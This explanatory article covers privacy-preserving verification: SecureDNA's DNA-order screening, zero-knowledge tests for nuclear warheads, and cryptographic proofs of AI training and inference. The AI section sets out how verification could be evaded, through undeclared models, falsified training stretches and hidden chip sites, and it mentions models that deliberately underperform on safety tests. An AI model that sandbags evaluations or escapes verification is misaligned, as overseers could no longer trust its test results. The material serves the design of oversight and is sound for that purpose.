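### Weaknesses around the cryptography

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the working software. The written descriptions left out too much, so they had to work out how the system operates partly from its source code. They modeled its protocols in a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run, including runs in which an attacker interferes.

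They found problems in the engineering around the cryptography, though they didn't break the cryptography itself. The software was supposed to let the manufacturer and the servers verify each other's identity, but only the manufacturer could do so. This weakened the limits on requests, which protect the list from mass guessing. SecureDNA says that possible sequences outnumber the permitted requests by more than a billion to one, but a limit on each manufacturer works only if the servers can identify which manufacturer is sending the requests.

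The software also failed to tie each database answer firmly enough to its question. If a later version had let manufacturers reconnect in a certain way, an attacker might have swapped answers unnoticed. The version that Sherman and colleagues examined did not allow such reconnection.

A third concern is how much depends on the SecureDNA Foundation. It issues the certificates at the top of each chain of trust, approves manufacturers and releases the software. Splitting the key among several servers protects the key from a thief who breaks into one or two of them, but everyone still has to trust the foundation.

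The developers replied that they rely heavily on detecting unusual behavior and intervening, using code the analysts had not seen. They also said that keeping the list secret was not very important because most hazards are already public, although a few newly discovered ones are not. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, noting that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need protection. Version 1.1.0 adopted their corrected method for verifying identities. Sherman and colleagues still called SecureDNA the most promising screening system when they presented the work in February 2026.

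### Sellers and machines outside the system

SecureDNA can check only the orders that manufacturers submit. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, so even screening 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA isn't enough. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide visibly screen orders. Many of the rest are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet addressed screening.

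Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. With 700 providers, almost 140 could still fail to do both. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds a goal of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell which providers might let an order through. This makes sense as a defense, but it also makes careless companies harder for the public to identify.

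The companies that do screen DNA orders seem fairly good at it. NIST, the American standards agency, runs monthly tests with SecureDNA and two other organizations, which it describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. As of July 2026, the median provider caught 96.75 percent of the known threats. The companies chose to take the test, though, so they may well be better than average.

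NIST also ordered DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, which laboratories need to develop diagnostic tests. Three of its twelve orders went through without follow-up. One of those three providers didn't screen orders and another recognized NIST as a legitimate customer, so these results don't show that all three would have supplied a stranger.

Laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, which can cost less than $50,000. SecureDNA can run on such a machine with the help of a $50 computer, and its decision there is final because no employee reviews it. As with client-side scanning, a device would check its owner's data and could block the owner's request. But a DNA synthesizer does only one job and holds no personal photos, so this seems much less intrusive than a scanner on every phone. Machines that people already own are a harder problem, because software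 can't screen jobs on a machine that doesn't run it.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and one of SecureDNA's designers, worries about buyers who split an order across several suppliers (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*). Each supplier would see only part of the order, however well it protected privacy. To detect this, somebody would have to keep records of orders from different suppliers and link those that went to the same buyer. Private set intersection could hide most of the sequences, but linking the orders would still mean tracking customers over time, the kind of monitoring Christiano's approach was supposed to avoid.

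Baum and colleagues suggest encrypting records of past orders and dividing the decryption keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search the records for whoever had ordered the DNA. This might deter attackers who fear being caught, but not the people Bostrom describes who would attack regardless of the consequences to themselves.

Synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that screening is necessary but is one measure among many, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

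### A list that outsiders cannot read

SecureDNA's database could in principle contain threats known only to a few people. Baum and colleagues imagine a system in which a scientist who spots a new danger tells only one approved curator, and the software then blocks orders for it without revealing what it is. Far fewer people would have to learn about a new weapon than with the message classifier.

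But outsiders could not check such an entry. A curator could delay a rival company's research by adding one of its harmless genes, or mark a sequence to learn who was working on it. Apple's blinded list of images had the same weakness, and the proofs of approval that Scheffler and colleagues designed for it might help here too. The possible harm is smaller, though, because a bad entry affects only people who order DNA, and they know when the system refuses an order and can complain.

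In the version that Baum and colleagues tested, every hazard on the list was public, so the manufacturer could see which pathogen an order had matched and look it up. That makes mistakes much easier to challenge, which may be a good reason to keep secret entries few and temporary.

### What the law requires

SecureDNA's designers hoped that a free, private system would make governments more willing to require screening. Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on orders from several companies but don't say how many companies use it for live orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it alongside commercial alternatives.

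China has no clear rule on screening DNA orders, though its Biosecurity Law has a few sections that "could plausibly be interpreted as calling for screening", according to ChinaTalk's *US-China Biorisk Cooperation*. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in 2024. The European Commission presented a draft Biotech Act in December 2025 (The Munich Eye, *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*), and national ministers reached a consensus on a directive in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts Britain and the EU among the places with their own screening initiatives, and expects American rules to spread without a treaty because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American customers.

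The United States has gone furthest toward compulsory screening, with a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers' identities and send every order of 50 letters or more through a screening service that NIST has verified. New machines must block any job that such a service hasn't authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

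CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It also excludes machines already in use, according to 王, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

Congress could close the first of these gaps. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider that sells to American customers to screen orders. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill, introduced on August 31, as still in committee. In June, scientists and former officials called for compulsory screening in a letter covered by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American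 manufacturers also support a law for the whole market, because companies that screen now compete with rivals that save money by not screening.

Supporters argue that a screening law would pay for itself. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack, and nobody knows the actual chance.

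Screening can be accurate and widely used without being private. Under the rules that NTI describes, a screening service could apparently qualify even if it read every order in full. The rules also require suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years, and screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST has not yet settled the details. If services must report every order they initially refuse, the FBI could receive thousands of reports a year about orders from working virologists, and a mistaken flag could have consequences for a scientist beyond some paperwork.

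## Can inspectors confirm a nuclear warhead without learning its design?

SecureDNA can hide its list of hazards because the list might help an attacker. Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of that problem because the object they must examine is itself secret. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want to know that the other is destroying real bombs and not casings full of scrap metal. But a measurement good enough to expose a convincing fake would also show the inspectors how a real bomb is built. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, call it a paradox that inspectors must become highly confident that a warhead is real while learning nothing about it.

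The conventional solution is an electronic "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead, analyzes the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. Like the sniffer dog, it reveals only the result, but somebody has to build it. If the host (the country that owns the warhead) builds the machine, the inspectors may suspect that it shows green for any object. If the inspectors build it, the host may suspect a hidden memory or transmitter. The inspectors can't take the machine apart afterwards to check, because it has held secret data. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an early version of the 2014 proposal, argues that such barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for either side to trust.

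Their alternative is never to record the secret. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the project began at a faculty lunch, where Alexander Glaser, who was working on warhead inspections, heard about zero-knowledge proofs from a computer scientist.

### Marbles, neutrons and bubbles

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) introduces the idea with marbles. Peggy has two cups that each hold 30 marbles. She wants to prove to Victor that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. In private, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets, so that adding a cup will bring each bucket to 100. Victor decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 for any other equal number in the cups, because Peggy would have changed the number in the buckets to match.

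Now suppose Peggy is cheating and one cup holds only 20. She can prepare one bucket with 70 marbles and one with 80, but she has to do it before Victor chooses. Half the time he will pair each cup with the wrong bucket and count 110 and 90. The buckets work like a commitment, because Peggy can't change them after she hears his choice.

For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits a row of glass tubes behind it. Each tube contains a gel full of tiny droplets, which neutrons can turn into bubbles that stay in place. The tube keeps a running total without electronics, and the host can add some bubbles in advance.

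Suppose a tube with nothing in front of it would collect 1,000 bubbles. An inch of steel blocks about 44 percent of the neutrons, so a tube behind it would collect 560. The host preloads that tube with the missing 440 and does the same for every other tube, which produces a negative of the warhead's image. If the inspectors test an identical warhead, every tube ends up with about 1,000 bubbles and the image is flat.

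Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe a full inspection:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that both accept as genuine, and on the total that each tube should reach.
2. The host privately preloads several sets of tubes for each of many viewing angles and neutron energies.
3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, then decides at random which set of tubes goes with the reference and which with each inspected item.
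4. The host exposes every item to the agreed number of neutrons, while both sides monitor the source.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. An item passes if every tube is close enough to the agreed total.
6. The inspector picks some tubes to reset and expose again, to check that they work.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal the design either. A tube that collects 1,000 bubbles on average typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host could preload exactly 440 bubbles, only the other 560 would vary, by about 24. An inspector who saw enough results could work backward from that smaller variation to the steel. The host therefore uses neutrons to preload the tubes too, so the preloaded and added bubbles both vary, and their total varies exactly as much as the count in a bare tube would. The inspector could have produced the same result with no warhead in the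 room, so a flat picture contains no information about the design.

A host with a fake warhead can prepare a second negative that matches it, but the inspector will pair each negative with the object it matches only half the time. The host's chance of passing five rounds in a row is one in 32, so five rounds detect the fake about 97 percent of the time.

Testing several items together is faster. Philippe and colleagues consider ten items, one of which is the reference. The host's best strategy for cheating is to fake the other nine and prepare nine matching negatives. The inspector then has a one-in-ten chance of assigning the only genuine negative to the reference, in which case nothing looks wrong. If the tubes fail to reveal a mismatch one time in ten, the host goes undetected 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent, of the time. A second, independent round reduces that to under 4 percent.

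### A test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried this at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under an aluminum hood. A generator fired neutrons at the cubes, and seven tubes stood in a row behind them. The neutrons had an energy of 14 million electronvolts, enough to pass through dense metal. Each exposure took about four minutes. Because bubbles hide one another in photographs, the team limited each exposure to about 120 bubbles per tube and added up ten exposures, for a total of about 1,200 per tube.

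The experiment used one genuine object and four fakes. Each object received a score for how far the readings from the seven tubes were from the agreed total. A genuine object would score about 7 from chance variation alone.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine object would score as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | Less than one in a quadrillion |
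| One steel cube added or removed | 88 or more | Less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The last fake is worrying because if inspectors rejected everything with a score that high, they would also reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine warheads. They would have to repeat the test or count more bubbles. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, describes an earlier run that aimed for only 154 bubbles per tube. With that few, a single inspection did not always reveal the same replacement.

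The experiment showed that the preloading works and that a matching object gives a flat result. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no uranium or plutonium, so it gives little evidence of how small a change inspectors could detect in a real bomb. The evidence on more realistic fakes comes from simulations. Glaser and Goldston simulated replacing a warhead's tungsten rings with lead, and removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of the total.

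### Telling isotopes apart

A cheating host could also keep a warhead's shape but change its isotopes, for example by using plutonium less suitable for weapons. Very fast neutrons reveal shape and density better than they reveal isotopes. Glaser and Goldston therefore simulated a second test with much slower neutrons, meant to distinguish a ball of plutonium containing 93.7 percent plutonium-239 from one containing 81.2 percent.

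At MIT, R. Scott Kemp, Areg Danagoulian and colleagues proposed a method in 2016 that detects isotopes directly. High-energy X-rays pass through the warhead onto a foil. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own precise energies and then gives off a characteristic glow. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer X-rays at those energies reach the foil, and the more weakly the same isotope glows there. The detectors face only the foil, and the host keeps the foil's composition secret, so inspectors can't tell whether a weak glow means a lot of the isotope in the warhead or very little in the foil. They repeat the measurement on the reference warhead with the same foil and check that the two results match.

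The foil acts as a physical encryption key. It scrambles the secret before the detectors measure anything, so ordinary electronic detectors can record the glow. But inspectors leave with a real measurement, rather than the flat picture that a successful test produces in the Princeton method, so the host has to be sure that nobody will ever find out what was in the foil. Danagoulian and colleagues later developed a version that uses neutrons and published an experimental demonstration in 2019.

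In 2023 Turturica and Iancu returned to a computer-based approach, proposing that a neural network judge warhead measurements under homomorphic encryption, which would hide the data from whoever ran the network. The two sides would still have to agree on who builds the equipment that takes and encrypts the measurements.

### Where does the first real warhead come from?

All the comparison methods need at least one warhead that the inspectors already know is real, and comparison alone can't establish that. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined this problem. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out that the Princeton protocol shows only that the objects are the same, so if the host presented only empty containers, they would all match.

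Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes. But a host that expected the inspection could have put a fake on one missile. Marleau and colleagues suggested letting inspectors choose several warheads at random from a large missile field and checking that they match. To fool that test, the host would have to put identical fakes on much of its deterrent.

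The reference also has to be present at every later inspection. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter account of the review, stresses how much this adds to the work of guarding it. The reference would stay in the host's country between inspections, possibly for years, so the inspectors would need seals or cameras that the host couldn't defeat. Anyone who swapped the reference for a fake could pass off matching fakes as genuine.

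Computers can repeat a zero-knowledge proof thousands of times, but each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to several hours, and the host has to preload new tubes every time. Marleau and colleagues doubt that anyone would make many more than a few dozen measurements per warhead.

They also found several ways the design could leak by accident. If the neutron generator failed to start, the tubes would contain only the preload, and the inspectors would see a negative of the warhead. If the warhead stood slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the picture. A misalignment too small to notice in one test could become visible after many. Inspectors would also want to test a fake to check that the equipment can reject one, and that test would reveal part of the preload.

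Shuffling the tubes before the inspectors see them would hide where the errors were, though the size of the errors might still reveal something. Glaser and Goldston propose instead that someone photograph the tubes without developing the film. The host checks the tubes in private and releases them to the inspectors only if they reveal nothing secret. The inspectors can then develop the film to confirm that the host didn't alter the tubes. But if the host refuses to release them, the inspectors can't know whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a fake warhead.

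A live zero-knowledge proof also fits poorly with the purpose of a treaty, because other countries would want evidence that the two sides weren't colluding. The record of the proof can't provide that evidence, since the two sides could have faked the record.

Marleau and colleagues did see many strengths, and they thought one of the more important was letting the inspector choose at the last minute which tubes go with which object. Doing this could improve other kinds of inspection too, because the host can keep control of the equipment without being able to rig the result in advance.

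### Passports for warheads

Even a perfect test of every warhead the host presents cannot reveal warheads the host has hidden. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but do not address it. Countries could make hiding warheads harder by exchanging records of where each one is and what happens to it, but they regard those records as secret too.

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose exchanging warhead records in sealed form. They are especially interested in Russia's shorter-range weapons, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 warheads that have not been monitored under past treaties. Each warhead would have a "passport", a chain of entries that record its location, condition, parts and any work done on it.

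1. Whenever a country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other country a commitment to the new entry.
2. With it comes a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, such as that dismantling happens only at agreed sites and that journeys take a plausible time.
3. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some commitments and asks to see particular details, such as the location.
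4. The first country reveals those details and shows that they match the commitment. Everything else stays sealed.

Suppose Russia asks about one entry, and the United States reveals that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. If the United States also reveals the link to the previous entry, Russia learns that both concern the same warhead. It can then deduce that the warhead was already at Pantex, because the rules don't allow a warhead to change location without a transport entry. Until a country reveals such links, the commitments don't show how many warheads there are. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so rewriting an old entry would break the chain.

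Each country might distrust the other's hash functions, so every commitment uses an American one and a Russian one side by side. A cheat would have to defeat both to change a committed entry. The pairing doesn't give secrecy the same protection, because a flaw that made either function leak its input would expose the entry.

Perry and Zhukov built a prototype that, on a rented server, took about 37 minutes to prove each update and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. They estimate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 gigabytes. Proving that many each day would take about 260 such servers, which a nuclear power could easily afford. Most of the computation comes from the two national hash functions, and a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would need less than a hundredth as many equations. The proofs also depend on elliptic curves, so the American agencies'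 December warning may affect them. Breaking the curves could let a country forge proofs of compliance, but it would not let anyone open or change the commitments, which use only hashes.

The records could be false. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep accurate inventories, because a military that loses track of its warheads risks theft or unauthorized use. Keeping a second, fake database would be expensive, and satellites might expose it. This argument is reasonable for warheads already in the system, but a country could leave 50 out from the start and still produce valid proofs about all the others.

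If a country declares that a bunker holds four warheads, inspectors can count them and use the neutron test to check that they are real. A fifth warhead would be evidence of cheating. Finding secret bunkers would still depend on satellites and spies.

### No treaty to verify

The researchers demonstrated a prototype of the passport system to the US State Department in 2023, but the United States and Russia have no treaty that would use it. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on their deployment of such weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep to the limits voluntarily and said he wanted a better treaty that included China (Arab News, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment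 limits*, 2026).

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally suspended both inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither suspension had anything to do with warhead designs leaking, so better cryptography would not have prevented them.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they announced no specific reductions or timetable for negotiations. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks,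 which may mark a change. If China joined, Perry and Zhukov's system would need more work, because they designed it around American and Russian record-keeping and say that China's still needs study.

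## Can AI developers prove what they trained and ran without revealing it?

Advanced AI could make it easier for small groups to build weapons of mass destruction, so rival states might one day agree to limit it, as they have limited nuclear warheads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check such an agreement. It considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so inspectors would watch only a small number of companies and government laboratories.

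Anyone checking an AI developer's claims might need to know how much computation (the number of arithmetic operations) the developer used to train a model, what data it used, whether the model it offers to the public is the one it declared, and whether that model passed a safety test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates computation by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the time they run. Meta used 16,384 chips and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations per second and reached 40 percent of that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days.

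The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, a total the same chips would reach in 18 days. But regulators depend on developers to report their own totals. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) said that no technical method existed for checking such claims.

Developers won't simply open their files to inspectors, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model itself, whereas a spy who learns a warhead's design still has to obtain plutonium and build the bomb. The training code and data would also help a rival build the next model. States have similar worries about revealing their military uses of AI, and each fears that others will cheat while it holds back.

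### Proving which model answered

Suppose a developer tests a cautious model and then secretly offers the public a different one. A proof of inference could expose this. (Inference means running a model that has finished training.)

1. The developer commits to the weights of the model it tested.
2. It runs the model on a prompt and keeps the intermediate results from every layer.
3. It proves that each layer's results follow from the previous layer's results and the committed weights.
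4. The inspector checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Most of the computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a verifier can check a product with much less work than computing it takes. Suppose the weights have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), the intermediate results have the rows (1, 2) and (5, 3), and the developer claims that the product has the rows (7, 7) and (23, 18). The verifier picks two random numbers, 3 and 2. Three times the first row of weights plus twice the second is (12, 11), and multiplying that row by the intermediate results gives (67, 57). Combining the rows of the claimed product in the same way gives the same result. If the developer had changed the first 7 to an 8, the second calculation would have given (70, 57), and the mismatch would have shown the verifier that the claimed product was wrong.

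For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Proof systems use a more elaborate version that works on committed numbers, so the verifier doesn't see the tables.

Rounding makes these proofs harder, because a proof needs exactly one right answer. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers first.

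In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. A year later, Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve handles an open model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor and keeps the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text.

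By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, which follows 1,024 others. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves entire replies, including the random choices between possible words. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

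The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model. For one model, Sable's version and the original differed on the most likely next token 13.7 percent of the time, and Sable's version scored 1.4 points lower on a general knowledge test. For the proofs to describe its real service, a developer would have to offer customers the converted model.

Song's design leaves the ordinary model running and proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation, with some tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, and they would not catch a company that hid one dangerous answer among many honest ones.

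Developers can prove a random sample of replies instead of every one. If proving a reply costs 90 times as much as running the model to produce it, proving one reply in 10,000 adds less than 1 percent to the bill. If a developer used an undeclared model for one reply in 100, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The developer would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the inspector had picked.

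### A safety test that hides the questions too

The same kind of proof can show how a model scored on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first fixes the scoring rule, then the developer commits to the model, and then the auditor reveals the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. Liang and colleagues estimate, by adding up separately measured parts, that proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens.

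The developer does see the questions, though. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen may not want to hand over a list of the hardest steps. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, keep both sides' secrets by running the test in a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a chip:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
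2. The sealed environment starts up and proves which software it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor encrypt the weights and the questions so that only that environment can read them.
4. The environment runs the test and releases the score, signed together with fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. When people later use the model, another sealed environment checks that its weights have the fingerprint of the tested version.

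Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model. Amazon's sealed environment couldn't use a graphics processor, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They expect an overhead of about five times with suitable processors. That may be pessimistic, because the H100's protected mode slowed language models only a little in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

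Security is a bigger obstacle than speed, because a state under inspection would have the chip in its own building. Nvidia says the H100's protected mode does not cover "Sophisticated Physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes these environments as better suited to tasks on a single processor than to a whole training run.

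A genuine score can still mislead because, as Schnabl and colleagues note, some models deliberately do badly on tests. A signature would show that the model really got a low score on bioweapons questions, but not whether it had deliberately underperformed.

### Checking a training run

Training is much harder to prove than inference. At each training step, the developer runs the model on some data, then calculates and applies a change to every weight. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with only 10.1 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. Proving is faster when the developer leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for the smaller of two add-ons.

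Training a leading model takes far more steps than that, on hundreds of billions of parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its computation by about 500,000. The 67-day run would then take about 90,000 years on the same chips. Even if the overhead fell to FlashProve's level for inference, the run would take 13 to 17 years.

Inspectors could instead check a random part of the run, using a training transcript. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023.

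1. Before training, the developer commits to the program, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, it regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and commits to it.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some of the stretches between snapshots at random.
4. A data center that both sides trust repeats each of those stretches and checks that it ends at the next snapshot.

Suppose the developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 stretches in a training run. Checking 60 at random will find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If it has falsified only one, 60 checks will find it 6 percent of the time. That is good enough to enforce a limit on total computation, because one stretch is a thousandth of the run, but not a ban on training with certain pathogen data, which might fit into one stretch.

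The two sides also need a data center they both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "a tall order". Each side might distrust a data center built by the other, as with the information barrier for warheads.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme that needs no shared data center. During training, the developer would publish commitments to the intermediate results, while the inspector's devices recorded a fingerprint of the traffic between servers. If the inspector questioned a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and prove in zero knowledge that sampled calculations matched both the commitments and the traffic fingerprint. Without the traffic records, a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

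They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs. Most of that comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover runs spread over several data centers. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both of which leading developers increasingly rely on.

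A commitment doesn't show what the data contains, so checking rules about data takes another step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the weights, and the developer proves that the answers are correct. But Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

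### Six layers of verification

Every method described so far checks what a developer has declared. Baker and colleagues point out that states also need to know whether anyone is using chips without declaring it. They propose six kinds of evidence, each meant to reveal violations even if the others fail.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Programs or models that differ from the declared ones | States may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
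| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the taps and the analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips doing more work than declared | Inspectors also need a trusted cluster to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Some people lie well |
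| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they studied need years of work, but say physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in.

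These schemes rely on hardware because large AI projects need physical resources that are hard to hide or replace. Few companies can make the chips, and a large project needs thousands of chips working together, which takes a lot of power. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code.

Scher and Thiergart particularly favor limits on how fast groups of chips can send data to each other. To train a model together, the groups have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 810 gigabytes and would take more than 22 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. The same connection could carry millions of words per second, so the chips could still answer users' questions. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today might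 later be too loose.

Progress on the devices has been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant guard for existing chips in less than two years. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presented a schematic design for a related device that records a cluster's traffic.

Baker and colleagues also called for pilot programs, and companies have since done some of the work. Anthropic says that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast developers may advance. Anthropic has also worked with the security firm Pattern Labs to outline a service in which users' data is readable only on servers that can prove what they are running, though noze quotes its description of the work as "just a sketch". For now, according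 to noze, the evidence a company can show an auditor from a live service is a log. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service have to switch that logging on.

### Chips that nobody declared

A developer could follow every rule in its declared data centers and train a forbidden model somewhere else, and all its proofs would still be valid. Similarly, a country could give valid proofs about the warheads it declared while hiding others.

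The hidden site wouldn't have to be enormous. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a dangerous model may also take fewer operations to train, in which case states would have to lower the threshold and look for smaller sites.

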